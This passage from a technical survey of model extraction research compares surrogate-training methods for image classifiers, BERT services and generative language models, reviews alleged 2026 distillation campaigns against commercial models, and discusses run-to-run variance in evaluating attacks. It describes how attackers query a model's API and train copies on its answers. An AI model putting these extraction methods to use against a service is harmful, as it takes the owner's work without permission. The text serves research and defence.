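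Oliynyk and colleagues reached their 78.55% agreement with 10,000 queries, not counting validation. They generated all the images with Stable Diffusion before the attack and used the surrogate to choose which ones to query. With a fixed pool, the attacker can again use ordinary training practices, including a validation split and retraining from scratch in each round.

The attacker starts with much more knowledge in this attack, though. They know the class names, have an image generator pretrained on real pictures, and start the surrogate from ImageNet weights. Randomly chosen images gave 73.40% agreement, so choosing the queries added about 5 points. A SimpleNet trained from random weights reached only 43.49%, so the surrogate's architecture and starting weights added about 30 points. Rosenthal and colleagues' surrogates start from random weights and would have trained on only 39 new batches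 after 10,000 queries. A fairer comparison would give both attacks the same starting weights.

Agreement also seems to level off at a lower value with the pre-generated images, reaching only 79.06% with 45,000 queries. An attacker who can make millions of queries still gets a better surrogate by training a generator.

Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, also use Stable Diffusion, because a generator with random weights wastes thousands of queries on noise before it makes useful images. They train the surrogate only once, after all the querying, and report 52.1% agreement on SVHN with 2,000 queries. Noise is sometimes useful, though, since Truong and colleagues' surrogate reached over 84% accuracy on SVHN from random inputs alone. Kariyappa and colleagues got only 10.00% on CIFAR-10 that way, no better than guessing.

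The description of DiMEx also doesn't explain how the attack can search for images on which the target's output has high entropy when the experiments assume hard labels, whose entropy is always zero. Entropy would then give the search no guidance, so any advantage may come simply from starting with realistic images.

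## Surrogates of language models

An attacker has to train and evaluate the surrogate differently when the target answers in text. The surrogate is nearly always a pretrained language model, because learning a language from the target's answers would take far too many queries. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) lists training from scratch as an option, but none of the attacks on text generators below uses it. The usual loss measures how well the surrogate predicts each next word of the target's answer. Attackers usually can't evaluate the surrogate by checking whether its label matches the target's, because the two models rarely give a single label.

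### Copying services built on BERT

Early attacks on language models resembled those on image classifiers because the targets had a limited set of possible answers. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied models built on BERT, a public language model that turns text into lists of numbers. The target's owner adds a small output layer to BERT and fine-tunes it, which means training the pretrained weights further on a particular task. The attacker does the same, but with the target's answers instead of real labels.

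This attacker had no examples from the target's task and queried the target with either strings of random words or text from Wikipedia. When a task needed a pair of sentences, the attacker made the second by copying the first and replacing three of its words at random. When it needed a question about a passage, they put a word such as "what" in front of words drawn from the passage. The table gives scores on real examples. For SQuAD, F1 measures the word overlap between two answers.

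| Task | Queries | Target | Surrogate, random words | Surrogate, Wikipedia | Agreement, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2: is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| MNLI: does one sentence imply another? | 392,702 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| SQuAD: find the answer in a passage | 87,599 | 90.6 F1 | 79.1 F1 | 86.1 F1 | 86.6 F1 |
| BoolQ: answer yes or no | 9,427 | 76.1% | failed to converge | 66.8% | 72.5% |

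The BoolQ surrogate was barely more accurate than a model that always gives the more common answer, which would be right 62.1% of the time. With fifty times as many queries, its accuracy rose to 72.7% and its agreement to 84.7%.

Using hard labels instead of soft labels lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.8 points, a much smaller loss than in most attacks on image models. One likely reason is that the targets often gave one label almost all the probability, even for nonsense inputs. In one example, the target gave a 99.89% probability that one string of random words contradicted another.

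Pretraining the surrogate mattered far more. Krishna and colleagues also trained QANet, a question-answering network with random initial weights apart from its pretrained word vectors. It reached 79.6 F1 when trained on real SQuAD questions and answers but only 58.9 with Wikipedia queries, a loss of 20.7 points, compared with 4.5 for BERT. XLNet, a stronger pretrained model, copied the BERT target better than a BERT surrogate did, with 89.2 F1 against 86.1. As with image surrogates, good pretraining seems to matter more than matching the target's architecture.

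Krishna and colleagues trained for three epochs and don't state a rule for choosing a checkpoint. In a side experiment with a few deliberately wrong answers, three epochs gave 86.3 F1 on SQuAD and ten gave 84.8, so the number of epochs has some effect. Validation on the attacker's own queries would have greatly underestimated the surrogate's agreement with the target on real questions. On held-out Wikipedia queries, the SQuAD surrogate's agreement with the target was only 59.2 F1, 27 points lower than on real questions. The answers to such queries depend heavily on chance. Five targets that differed only in their random seed agreed with one another at 90.4 F1 on real questions but at 53.0 on the Wikipedia queries.

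A follow-up, *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021), fine-tuned a public BERT model in the same way to copy sentiment and topic classifiers, and then used the surrogates to craft adversarial examples.

### The loss for generated text

A generative language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Let $p$ be the target's probabilities, $q_\theta$ the surrogate's, *x* the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the tokens of the target's answer. With full access to $p$, the attacker could match the two models' probabilities at every position. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains what happens when the service returns only text: the soft label at each position collapses to a hard label on the token that the target wrote, and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy:

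$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If the surrogate gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. The sum covers only the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. Researchers call this method sequence-level knowledge distillation (SeqKD).

These hard labels can carry more information than an image classifier's, because many services draw each token at random according to the target's probabilities. Averaged over such answers, the loss is

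$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(p) + D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)$$

where $H(p)$ is the target's entropy, which the attacker can't change. The surrogate therefore has the same optimum as with soft labels, though the attacker may need many answers to get close to it. If the target always writes its likeliest token, as in Liu and colleagues' comparison of six attacks, its text no longer shows how likely the alternatives were.

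Exact agreement is nearly useless as a score for long answers. A surrogate with a 99% chance of matching each of 300 tokens would reproduce the whole answer only about 5% of the time, and a good paraphrase would count as a failure. Researchers instead use benchmarks with known answers, text similarity measures, or a second language model as a judge.

### Training offline or on the surrogate's own answers

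SeqKD is entirely offline, meaning the attacker collects the target's answers once and then trains the surrogate on them like any other dataset. For example, *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) fine-tunes surrogates on 4,000 answers with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of added ones.

During this training, the surrogate always predicts the next token from the target's text. In use, it continues from its own text, so an early mistake can lead to more. The training also includes no examples of what to avoid. Two recent methods are meant to fix these problems by training on the surrogate's answers as well.

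Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, collect those answers only once. Before any training, the surrogate answers every prompt. The attacker then fine-tunes it on the target's answers as a warm-up, and finally trains it to prefer the target's answer $y^+$ to its own original answer $y^-$. This last step minimises the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y^+) - r(y^-)\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log q_\theta(y \mid x) - \log q_w(y \mid x)$$

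Here $q_w$ is the surrogate after the warm-up, and *r(y)* measures how much more likely an answer has become since then. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. At first $q_\theta$ equals $q_w$, so both values of *r* are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training multiplies the probability of the target's answer by $e^5$ and divides the probability of the surrogate's old answer by $e^5$, the loss falls to 0.31.

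Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, use fresh answers throughout. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), adds a discriminator *D*, a second language model that learns to tell the target's answers from the surrogate's:

1. Fine-tune the surrogate on the target's answers for one epoch, and train the discriminator alongside it.
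2. Have the surrogate write eight answers to each prompt in a batch.
3. Score each answer with the discriminator, and make answers that score above the average of their eight more likely.
4. Adjust the discriminator to score the target's answer higher than the surrogate's.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for two more epochs.

The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\max_{q_\theta}\ \min_{D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(D(y^+) - D(y^s)\big)\big]$$

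where $y^s$ is an answer that the surrogate has just written. Data-free attacks on images have a similar contest, but this one needs no further queries because the target's answers are already stored.

| | SeqKD, run by Ye and colleagues | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 200,000 | 200,000 | about 192,000 |
| Epochs | 3 | 1 warm-up, 2 with discriminator | 3 warm-up, 1 of DPO |
| Batch size | 256 | 256 | 32 |
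| Surrogate's own answers | none | 8 new ones per prompt in each GAD epoch | 1 per prompt, before training |
| Checkpoint | highest judge score with acceptable length | the same | "best" one from the warm-up, criterion not given |
| Separate validation data | none named | none named | none named |

### Results and comparisons

Both groups copied OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat and used an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, as the judge. For each prompt, GPT-4o writes a reference answer and grades both that answer and the surrogate's from 1 to 10. If the reference answer's grade is *R* and the surrogate's is *S*, the score is 100 × *S*/(*S* + *R*), averaged over the prompts, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7 on 500 held-out prompts.

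| Surrogate | Before training | SeqKD | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

SODA's lead is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues took the scores in the other columns from Ye and colleagues' paper. They describe the setups as identical, but the reported settings differ. SODA's warm-up alone made about 18,000 weight updates, while the SeqKD surrogates had about 2,400 in total. In the final test, SODA's surrogates chose the most likely token at each step, while the others sampled their tokens. Either difference could explain SODA's average lead of 0.9 points over GAD.

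Chen and colleagues' ablations are better evidence because each changes only one thing. Replacing the surrogate's original answers with new ones during DPO lowered the 3-billion-parameter Qwen surrogate's score from 49.2 to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on when the replacement happened. Chen and colleagues think the new answers were too close to the target's to give a clear contrast.

Liu and colleagues ran SODA and GAD with only 1,000 queries and found little or no benefit over SeqKD. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 61.12% for SODA, 55.80% for GAD and 61.10% for SeqKD. But their version of SODA takes the rejected answers from the surrogate after SeqKD training instead of before it, and Chen and colleagues' ablation suggests that this change hurts performance. Both methods were also designed for more answers than this test provided.

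The comparison also shows how much a pretrained surrogate can do before it learns anything from the target. The similarity scores in the table are BERTScores, which compare the surrogate's and the target's answers using a language model's representations of their words. They are scaled so that values near zero mean little resemblance. Model Leeching trains only on the answer text it extracts from the target's reply, and QEDKS builds follow-up questions from earlier answers.

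| Attack | Accuracy, 100 queries | Accuracy, 1,000 | Accuracy, 10,000 | Similarity, 100 | Similarity, 1,000 | Similarity, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

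With 100 queries, SeqKD updates the surrogate's weights about four times, yet the surrogate scores as well as it does with 1,000 queries. The surrogate, an 8-billion-weight Llama model already trained to follow instructions, probably had nearly all of this ability before extraction. Liu and colleagues don't list its scores before extraction, so the table can't show how much any attack improved it.

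### Copying style more than ability

A surrogate can copy its target's style without acquiring its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights for one epoch on conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best surrogate's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

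However, training lowered the 13-billion-weight model's factual accuracy. Its score fell from 20 to 15 on Natural Questions, a set of questions about facts in Wikipedia, while ChatGPT scored 31. Its style still moved steadily closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also did so 13% of the time, and the surrogate with the most training data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. The crowd workers seem to have mistaken confident, well-organised answers for correct ones, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same trend.

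Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT generated in the style of Natural Questions, it scored 27. The weaker result from broad imitation therefore shows that broad conversations taught these surrogates little about facts the conversations rarely covered, not that a surrogate can learn only style. Gudibande and colleagues also acknowledge that they tried only simple ways of collecting data and only supervised training.

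Later developers trained surrogates on explanations and reasoning as well as final answers. *TraceForge* (2026) cites Orca, which was trained on a larger model's explanations, and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used its reasoning to train smaller models. Unlike a bare answer, a written-out solution shows the surrogate a method it can apply to new problems.

Surrogates can copy even reasoning superficially, though. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) finds that they reproduce the length of a target's reasoning without the policy behind it. The surrogates' average correlation with human cognition was 0.34, compared with 0.53 for the models they started from. This is a reason for caution about how surrogates reason, but a model can reason unlike a person and still get the right answer.

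*Asking Back* (2026) offers a different reply to the view that imitation copies only surface features. Its surrogates, from three model families, learned two conversational habits from a Llama target, one of which was ending answers with a clarifying question. The two habits shared no wording or sentence structure, so the surrogates had apparently learned when to check what a user wants. This goes beyond copying phrases, though it is still a behavior rather than new knowledge.

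### Choosing a checkpoint

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares several rules for choosing a checkpoint from a finished run: keep the last one, the one with the lowest validation loss, the one whose generated answers are most often correct, or the one that agrees best with the other checkpoints. The agreement rule needs only prompts, so an attacker could use it without querying the target model for validation data. But if most checkpoints share a mistake, the rule favours those that make it.

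Validation loss takes little compute to measure, but it weights every token equally. Suppose a 300-token answer contains one important date, and the surrogate's probability for the correct date falls from 0.9 to 0.01. The average loss per token rises by only 0.015. A checkpoint that gets the date wrong could therefore still be selected if it predicts the target's phrasing slightly better. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that text mixes the target's decisions with its style, and that the unfamiliar style adds considerably to a small surrogate's loss. Much of the improvement in validation loss may therefore come from learning the target's style.

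Benchmarks test ability more directly, but a surrogate can score well on them even when it no longer writes properly. With 10,000 queries, Liu and colleagues' SeqKD surrogate kept its accuracy while the share of repeated four-word sequences in its answers rose from 12% to 46%. Five of the six benchmarks don't involve any writing, because the researchers compare the probabilities the surrogate gives to the listed options. They always keep the final checkpoint, so they couldn't go back to one from before the repetition set in. Selecting a checkpoint on benchmarks alone might not have helped, since accuracy hardly changed.

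A judge model reads whole answers and would probably detect such repetition, but style can distort its scores. Ye and colleagues instructed GPT-4o, their judge, to consider the level of detail, which may favour longer answers. Their GAD surrogate, which has 14 billion weights, scored 52.1, slightly above the target's 51.7, and its answers averaged 439 tokens against the target's 329. A score above the target's can't measure how faithfully the surrogate imitates it.

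Answer length doesn't fully explain the scores. On another set of prompts, the untrained 3-billion Qwen model wrote 521 tokens on average and scored 47.3, while the target wrote 379 and scored 49.9. In nearly all comparisons, human raters also preferred GAD's answers to those of the SeqKD and untrained models more than half the time. But when Ye and colleagues stopped updating the discriminator that judged answers during training, the surrogate learned within about 300 updates to exploit it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. This may be why they chose only checkpoints whose answers were an acceptable length, although they don't define the range.

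Each run saved a checkpoint every 50 updates, so the judge had about 48 to choose from. If the checkpoint was chosen using the 500 test prompts, the reported scores are somewhat too high. A few hundred more of the 200,000 available prompts could easily have been set aside for selection.

### Reported distillation campaigns

In 2026, AI companies accused competitors of copying their models on a far larger scale than in these experiments. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own, 80 times the number of prompts in Ye and colleagues' experiment. In September, Anthropic reported almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов,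 2026) says that Anthropic attributed 151 million of them, from May to July, to a campaign by Alibaba.

That month, a joint cybersecurity advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's original three. It alleged that they extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, that DeepSeek used the data to train its R1 and V3 models, and that Alibaba used it to improve its Qwen models. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new measures had cut the amount of harvested data by around 90% to 99%.

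Very little is public about the training that followed. The number of exchanges is only an upper limit on the number of training examples, since a developer may discard most of the answers or use some only for testing. The accusations don't specify the number of epochs, the loss, how the developers chose checkpoints or how much other data they mixed in. Without a comparison model trained on everything except the target's answers, outsiders can't tell how much of R1's or Qwen's ability came from the models their developers allegedly copied.

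## Run-to-run variation and fair comparison of attacks

Training a surrogate twice on the same answers usually gives two different networks, because the initial weights and the batch order are random and even the arithmetic can differ slightly between runs. This variation limits how closely a surrogate can match its target. It also makes published attacks hard to rank, because many of the differences between them are no larger than those between two runs of one attack.

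### Repeating the target's own training

Jagielski and colleagues measured this variation for an unusually well-informed attacker, who has the target's training data and knows exactly how the owner trained it. They trained a target on Fashion-MNIST, used it to label data, and trained surrogates on the labels with the same procedure. In some runs the surrogate also shared the target's random seed for initial weights, batch order or both. They repeated each run ten times.

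The table shows agreement on three kinds of input. The adversarial examples came from the target itself, with each pixel changed by up to about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Shared randomness | Test images | Adversarial examples | Uniformly random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and batch order | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Batch order only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Initial weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
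| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

In the first row, the only remaining difference was in the graphics processor (GPU). GPUs add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary between runs, which changes the rounding. Over thousands of weight updates, these differences grew until the networks disagreed on 6.3% of test images. With nothing shared, they disagreed on 6.6%, so matching the seeds hardly helped on ordinary images. The 0.6-point range in the test column may be noise, since sharing nothing gave higher agreement than sharing only one of the two seeds. Jagielski and colleagues don't report the spread across the ten runs, which would show whether it is.

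On the other inputs, sharing both seeds raised agreement by 5.5 to 6.5 points, but sharing only one didn't raise it. Two runs presumably diverge as soon as either the weights or the batches differ. Returning to the same saved weights in every round may therefore not make rounds easier to compare, as some attackers intend, because the batches still change. The evidence is indirect, though, since the experiment measured agreement on individual inputs and not how closely the scores of two runs correlate.

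Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the target's exact training set can't exceed about 93.4% agreement, but that figure applies to one dataset and to networks with about 90% accuracy. Their own MixMatch surrogates reached 97.61% on SVHN, and Xiao and colleagues' widened surrogate reached 98.99% on CIFAR-10. An attacker can also query many more inputs than the owner trained on, and the target's answers provide information about that particular model that repeating its training would not.

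Most attackers know far less than the one in this experiment. They lack the training data and settings as well as the seeds, so they have even less chance of reproducing the random variation in one training run. A better standard for them than 100% agreement is how often the target would agree with a copy that its owner retrained with a new seed. By that standard, Krishna and colleagues' SQuAD surrogate was only about 4 points short, at 86.6 F1 against 90.4 for targets that differed only in their seed.

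Agreement also needs a low-end baseline, because two networks that learn the same task will agree on most inputs even if neither has copied the other. In Jagielski and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, a 200-layer network trained on a tenth of the images with the dataset's own labels agreed with the target on the top five classes 84.96% of the time. Training on the target's answers instead raised this to 86.36%. With all the images, the figures were 95.11% and 96.24%. Reporting only the 96.24% would make the queries look much more valuable than they were.

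### Correct answers and mistakes

Randomness in training doesn't affect all inputs equally. Jagielski and colleagues found that agreement was easiest to achieve on prototypical images, the ones most representative of their class. Oliynyk and colleagues found a similar split in *Attackers Can Do Better*, where a pretrained ResNet-34 surrogate reproduced 98.44% of the correct answers of a ResNet-34 target trained from scratch, but only 21.13% of its mistakes.

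They suggest that randomness mainly affects how a surrogate learns the target's mistakes, which seems right. Any competent network will find the correct answer to an easy image, while a mistake often depends on chance in one training run. But randomness isn't the only cause of the low figure, since the share rose to about half when the target had also started from ImageNet weights.

Overall agreement was 93.50%, but the surrogate copied only 135 of the target's 639 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. This failure is barely visible in the overall figure, so an attacker who wants to study the target's weaknesses should measure agreement on the target's mistakes separately. Most attackers would need some true labels to do this, but researchers already have them.

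### Does the target's accuracy cap agreement?

Oliynyk and colleagues also argue that the target's accuracy limits agreement. They base this on fifteen comparisons in which the surrogate had the same architecture as its target, and agreement stayed below the target's accuracy in all of them.

The definition of agreement doesn't impose any such limit. Let *a* be the target's accuracy, *p* the share of its correct answers that the surrogate matches, and *q* the share of its mistakes that the surrogate matches. Then

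$$\text{Agreement} = a\,p + (1-a)\,q$$

which exceeds *a* whenever

$$(1-a)\,q > a\,(1-p)$$

Agreement is higher than the target's accuracy if the surrogate copies more of the target's mistakes than it misses of the target's correct answers. In one of Oliynyk and colleagues' own experiments, a ResNet-34 surrogate missed 141 of the SimpleNet target's correct answers and copied 160 of its mistakes, so agreement was 91.95% while the target's accuracy was 91.76%.

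A lead of 19 images could easily be chance, but other results also exceed the supposed limit. Oliynyk and colleagues list an earlier attack by Pape and colleagues that does so, and several results from other studies exceed it by more.

| Attack | Task | Target's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliynyk and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 91.76% | 91.95% |
| Pape and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 93.70% | 94.09% |
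| Jagielski and colleagues, MixMatch with 4,000 queries | SVHN | 97.36% | 97.61% |
| Jagielski and colleagues, repeated training | Fashion-MNIST | about 90% | 93.4% |
| Krishna and colleagues | SST2 | 93.1% | 94.9% |
| Krishna and colleagues, fifty times the usual queries | BoolQ | 76.1% | 84.7% |

SST2 and BoolQ have only two possible answers, so when the surrogate and the target are both wrong on an input, they give the same wrong answer. This makes mistakes easier to match. Fashion-MNIST has ten classes, but a surrogate that agrees with a 90%-accurate target on 93.4% of inputs must still copy at least a third of the target's mistakes.

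Surrogates agree with their targets most often on inputs the target classifies correctly, so the same attack tends to reach higher agreement with a more accurate target. In the CIFAR-10 attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues compare, the targets' accuracy ranges from 81.74% to 95.75% and is missing for many of them. Ranking these attacks by agreement therefore partly reflects how accurate their targets are.

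### Noise in ActiveThief's results

Pal and colleagues tested their attack with five query budgets on six datasets, so their results show in unusual detail how the scores change. They don't report how many times they ran each attack or how much the scores varied between runs, but the scores contain some evidence of noise. The table shows agreement on IMDB, where the target classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

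| Selection rule | 10,000 queries | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.67% | 78.79% | 74.70% | 80.71% | 79.23% |
| Least certain | 73.48% | 78.12% | 81.78% | 82.10% | 82.17% |
| Most varied | 77.67% | 78.96% | 80.24% | 81.58% | 82.90% |

With random selection, agreement fell by 4.09 points when the budget rose from 15,000 to 20,000. The extra labels are very unlikely to have made the surrogate worse, and the test reviews were the same, so the most likely cause is an unlucky training run or choice of texts.

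The dip also distorts the comparison between selection rules. At 20,000 queries, choosing the least certain texts appears to beat random selection by 7.08 points. At 25,000 the lead is 1.39 points, and at 15,000 random selection is slightly ahead. Testing only at 20,000 queries would therefore greatly overstate the benefit of choosing the least certain texts.

Such large drops are rare. Across all datasets and selection rules, agreement dropped in 10 of the 96 steps from one budget to the next, and eight of those drops were smaller than 0.7 points. Counting drops underestimates the noise, though, because the usual gain from more queries can hide an unlucky run.

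The results show that choosing queries helps with image classifiers. The rule that combines variety with closeness to a class boundary beat random selection in 13 of 15 comparisons, by 1.8 points on average. Chance would rarely produce such a consistent lead, although the comparisons on each dataset share a target and aren't fully independent.

It is much less clear which selection rule is best. Pal and colleagues point out that the combined rule won 8 of the 15 experiments, but each time by less than a point. On CIFAR-10, the same rule did worse than random selection with 10,000 and 25,000 queries. A second set of runs could easily produce a different winner.

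Doubling the number of rounds from 10 to 20 raised agreement on CIFAR-10 by 0.03 points, or three test images. Extra rounds may still help, because noise could have hidden a real gain. The comparison is also slightly biased against 20 rounds. Pal and colleagues used whichever selection rule had scored highest with 10 rounds, so the 10-round score is probably too high, just as the validation score of the best of many checkpoints is.

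### What a single run can't show

A researcher who runs each attack only once can't estimate how much the scores vary between runs, so they can't tell whether a two-point lead is large or small. Suppose each attack's score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The table shows how often a single run of each attack would rank the worse one first, and how many runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

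| True lead of the better attack | Chance of the wrong order with one run each | Runs needed per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36% | about 64 |
| 1 point | 24% | about 17 |
| 2 points | 8% | about 6 |

Detecting a large effect takes far fewer runs. Jagielski and colleagues ran MixMatch and ordinary training five times each and found that the variance was much smaller than the gap between them. With 250 SVHN queries the gap was 17 points, so five runs were plenty. They also took the median accuracy of the last 20 checkpoints in each run, which keeps one bad checkpoint from distorting a run's score.

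What the researcher repeats matters too. Retraining on stored answers leaves out the variation that comes from choosing different inputs. Repeating the whole attack includes that variation, and repeating it on several targets shows whether the result depends on one of them. If a researcher uses *T* targets, runs *A* attacks on each and trains *R* final surrogates on each attack's stored answers, the variance of the average score is

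$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{TA} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{TAR}$$

where the three σ's are the standard deviations due to the target, the attack's choice of queries and the final training. Suppose that each is one point and the researcher can afford ten final surrogates. Training all ten on the answers from one attack gives a standard error of 1.45 points. Training one for each of ten targets gives 0.55. Someone who cares about only one particular target can ignore the first term, but the second still doesn't shrink with more retraining.

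### Seeds in parameter-recovery attacks

Attacks that calculate the target's weights directly, without training a surrogate, have the same problem with randomness. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) combined two earlier attacks in one codebase and found that some reported improvements came from unfair comparisons. Earlier work had compared results across targets that differed in size, depth or whether they were trained on random data or standard datasets. It had also compared results across different random seeds for training the target or running the attack.

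The target's seed can greatly affect how long an attack takes. Foerster and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST with different seeds but the same architecture, two hidden layers of 64 units each. Recovering the second layer's weights, apart from their scale and sign, took 496 seconds on average for one network and 4,650 seconds for the other. It took 135 seconds for a network of the same size trained on random data. Their improvements made the whole attack about 1.2 times as fast, so if the old and new versions had been timed on different targets, the effect of the seed could easily have been mistaken for the effect of the improvements.

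The attack's seed matters as well. On a network with three hidden layers of 16 units each, the attack took over 1,000 seconds with each of three seeds and got 4, 5 and 10 of the second layer's units wrong. With a fourth seed it took 54 seconds and made no mistakes, so a paper that used only this seed would have described the attack as fast and exact.

Even four seeds are sometimes too few. Foerster and colleagues report that discarding redundant data halved the time for a 64-unit MNIST layer, averaged over four attack seeds. But in their timings of the faster 64-unit network, the mean was 496 seconds and the standard deviation across seeds was about 390, so an average over four seeds has a standard error of nearly 200 seconds. With that much noise, a twofold speedup is convincing only if it appears when runs are compared seed by seed.

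These numbers are running times, and nothing suggests that a trained surrogate's agreement varies ninefold. But for agreement too, repeating an attack on one target shows only how much the attack varies, not whether that target was unusually easy to copy.

### Equal agreement, different behaviour

Two surrogates can also agree with the target equally often but treat groups of people differently. Suppose a target approves 200 of 500 loan applicants in each of two groups. One surrogate rejects 25 of the approved applicants in each group, and another rejects 50 of them, all in the second group. Both agree with the target on 95% of the 1,000 applicants. The first approves 35% of each group, while the second approves 40% of the first group and 30% of the second.

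*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* looks for such differences in real data. Multiplicity means that many different models fit the same data about equally well. For each dataset, the researchers trained one target and extracted one surrogate with each of two attacks. They made variants of each surrogate by leaving dropout on during inference, which disabled a random 1% to 10% of its units. They sampled 5,000 variants at each dropout rate, or 500 for the text classifier.

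They use two main measures of disagreement. If $h_0$ is the original surrogate, *S* the set of variants and *n* the number of test inputs, then

$$\text{Discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

$$\text{Ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

where **1**[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that any one variant changes. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one variant changes the answer.

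On a set of chest X-rays, the variants agreed with the target about 96% of the time. No variant changed more than 4.35% of the surrogate's answers, yet ambiguity ranged from 30% to 74%, depending on the attack and the dropout rate. On the task of predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, discrepancy was 8% to 10% even at low dropout rates.

The ambiguity figures are less alarming than they look because ambiguity grows with the number of variants. If each of 5,000 variants had a 0.1% chance of changing any given answer, about 99% of inputs would be ambiguous, even though a typical variant would change only one answer in a thousand. Something similar seems to have happened on a task of predicting whether people have moved house, where ambiguity reached 100% at low dropout rates while discrepancy stayed close to zero. Discrepancy is the more useful measure for someone who will deploy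 a single surrogate.

The researchers also compared outcomes for White and Black people on three census tasks. They measured, for example, the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, and the same difference among people whose true label was positive. These gaps differed between variants, most clearly on the income task. Agreement on that task fell somewhat as the dropout rate rose, so some of the variation comes from variants that were worse copies.

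The main limitation is that the variants aren't the surrogates an attacker would get by rerunning the attack. Switching off units damages a finished network, while retraining produces a new one that may have learned different things. The paper argues that its method probably underestimates the true variety. That may be right, given that Jagielski and colleagues' retrained networks disagreed on more than 6% of Fashion-MNIST test images. It would be better to test this directly by repeating each attack with 20 seeds, keeping the surrogates with nearly equal agreement and comparing their errors for each group.

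### What a fair comparison needs

In *I Stolenly Swear*, Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks into 24 scenarios based on the attacker's knowledge. The scenarios combine four kinds of data, three kinds of output from the target, and whether the surrogate has the target's architecture. They consider two attacks comparable only if they belong to the same scenario. Few pairs of attacks meet this standard, because the largest scenario contains at most 11 of the 47 papers and a quarter of the scenarios contain none.

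They also recommend releasing the code and using either the same target as earlier work or one with similar accuracy. Their recommendations don't cover random seeds, repeated runs or measures of spread. The table adds these, along with the training choices that most often distort comparisons.

| | Keep equal between attacks | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Target | the same trained networks, preferably several with different seeds | accuracy, starting weights, agreement with a retrained copy |
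| Random seeds | number of full repetitions; starting samples within each repetition | which sources of randomness changed between runs |
| Spread | number of targets and of final surrogates per attack | every run's score, or the mean and standard deviation |
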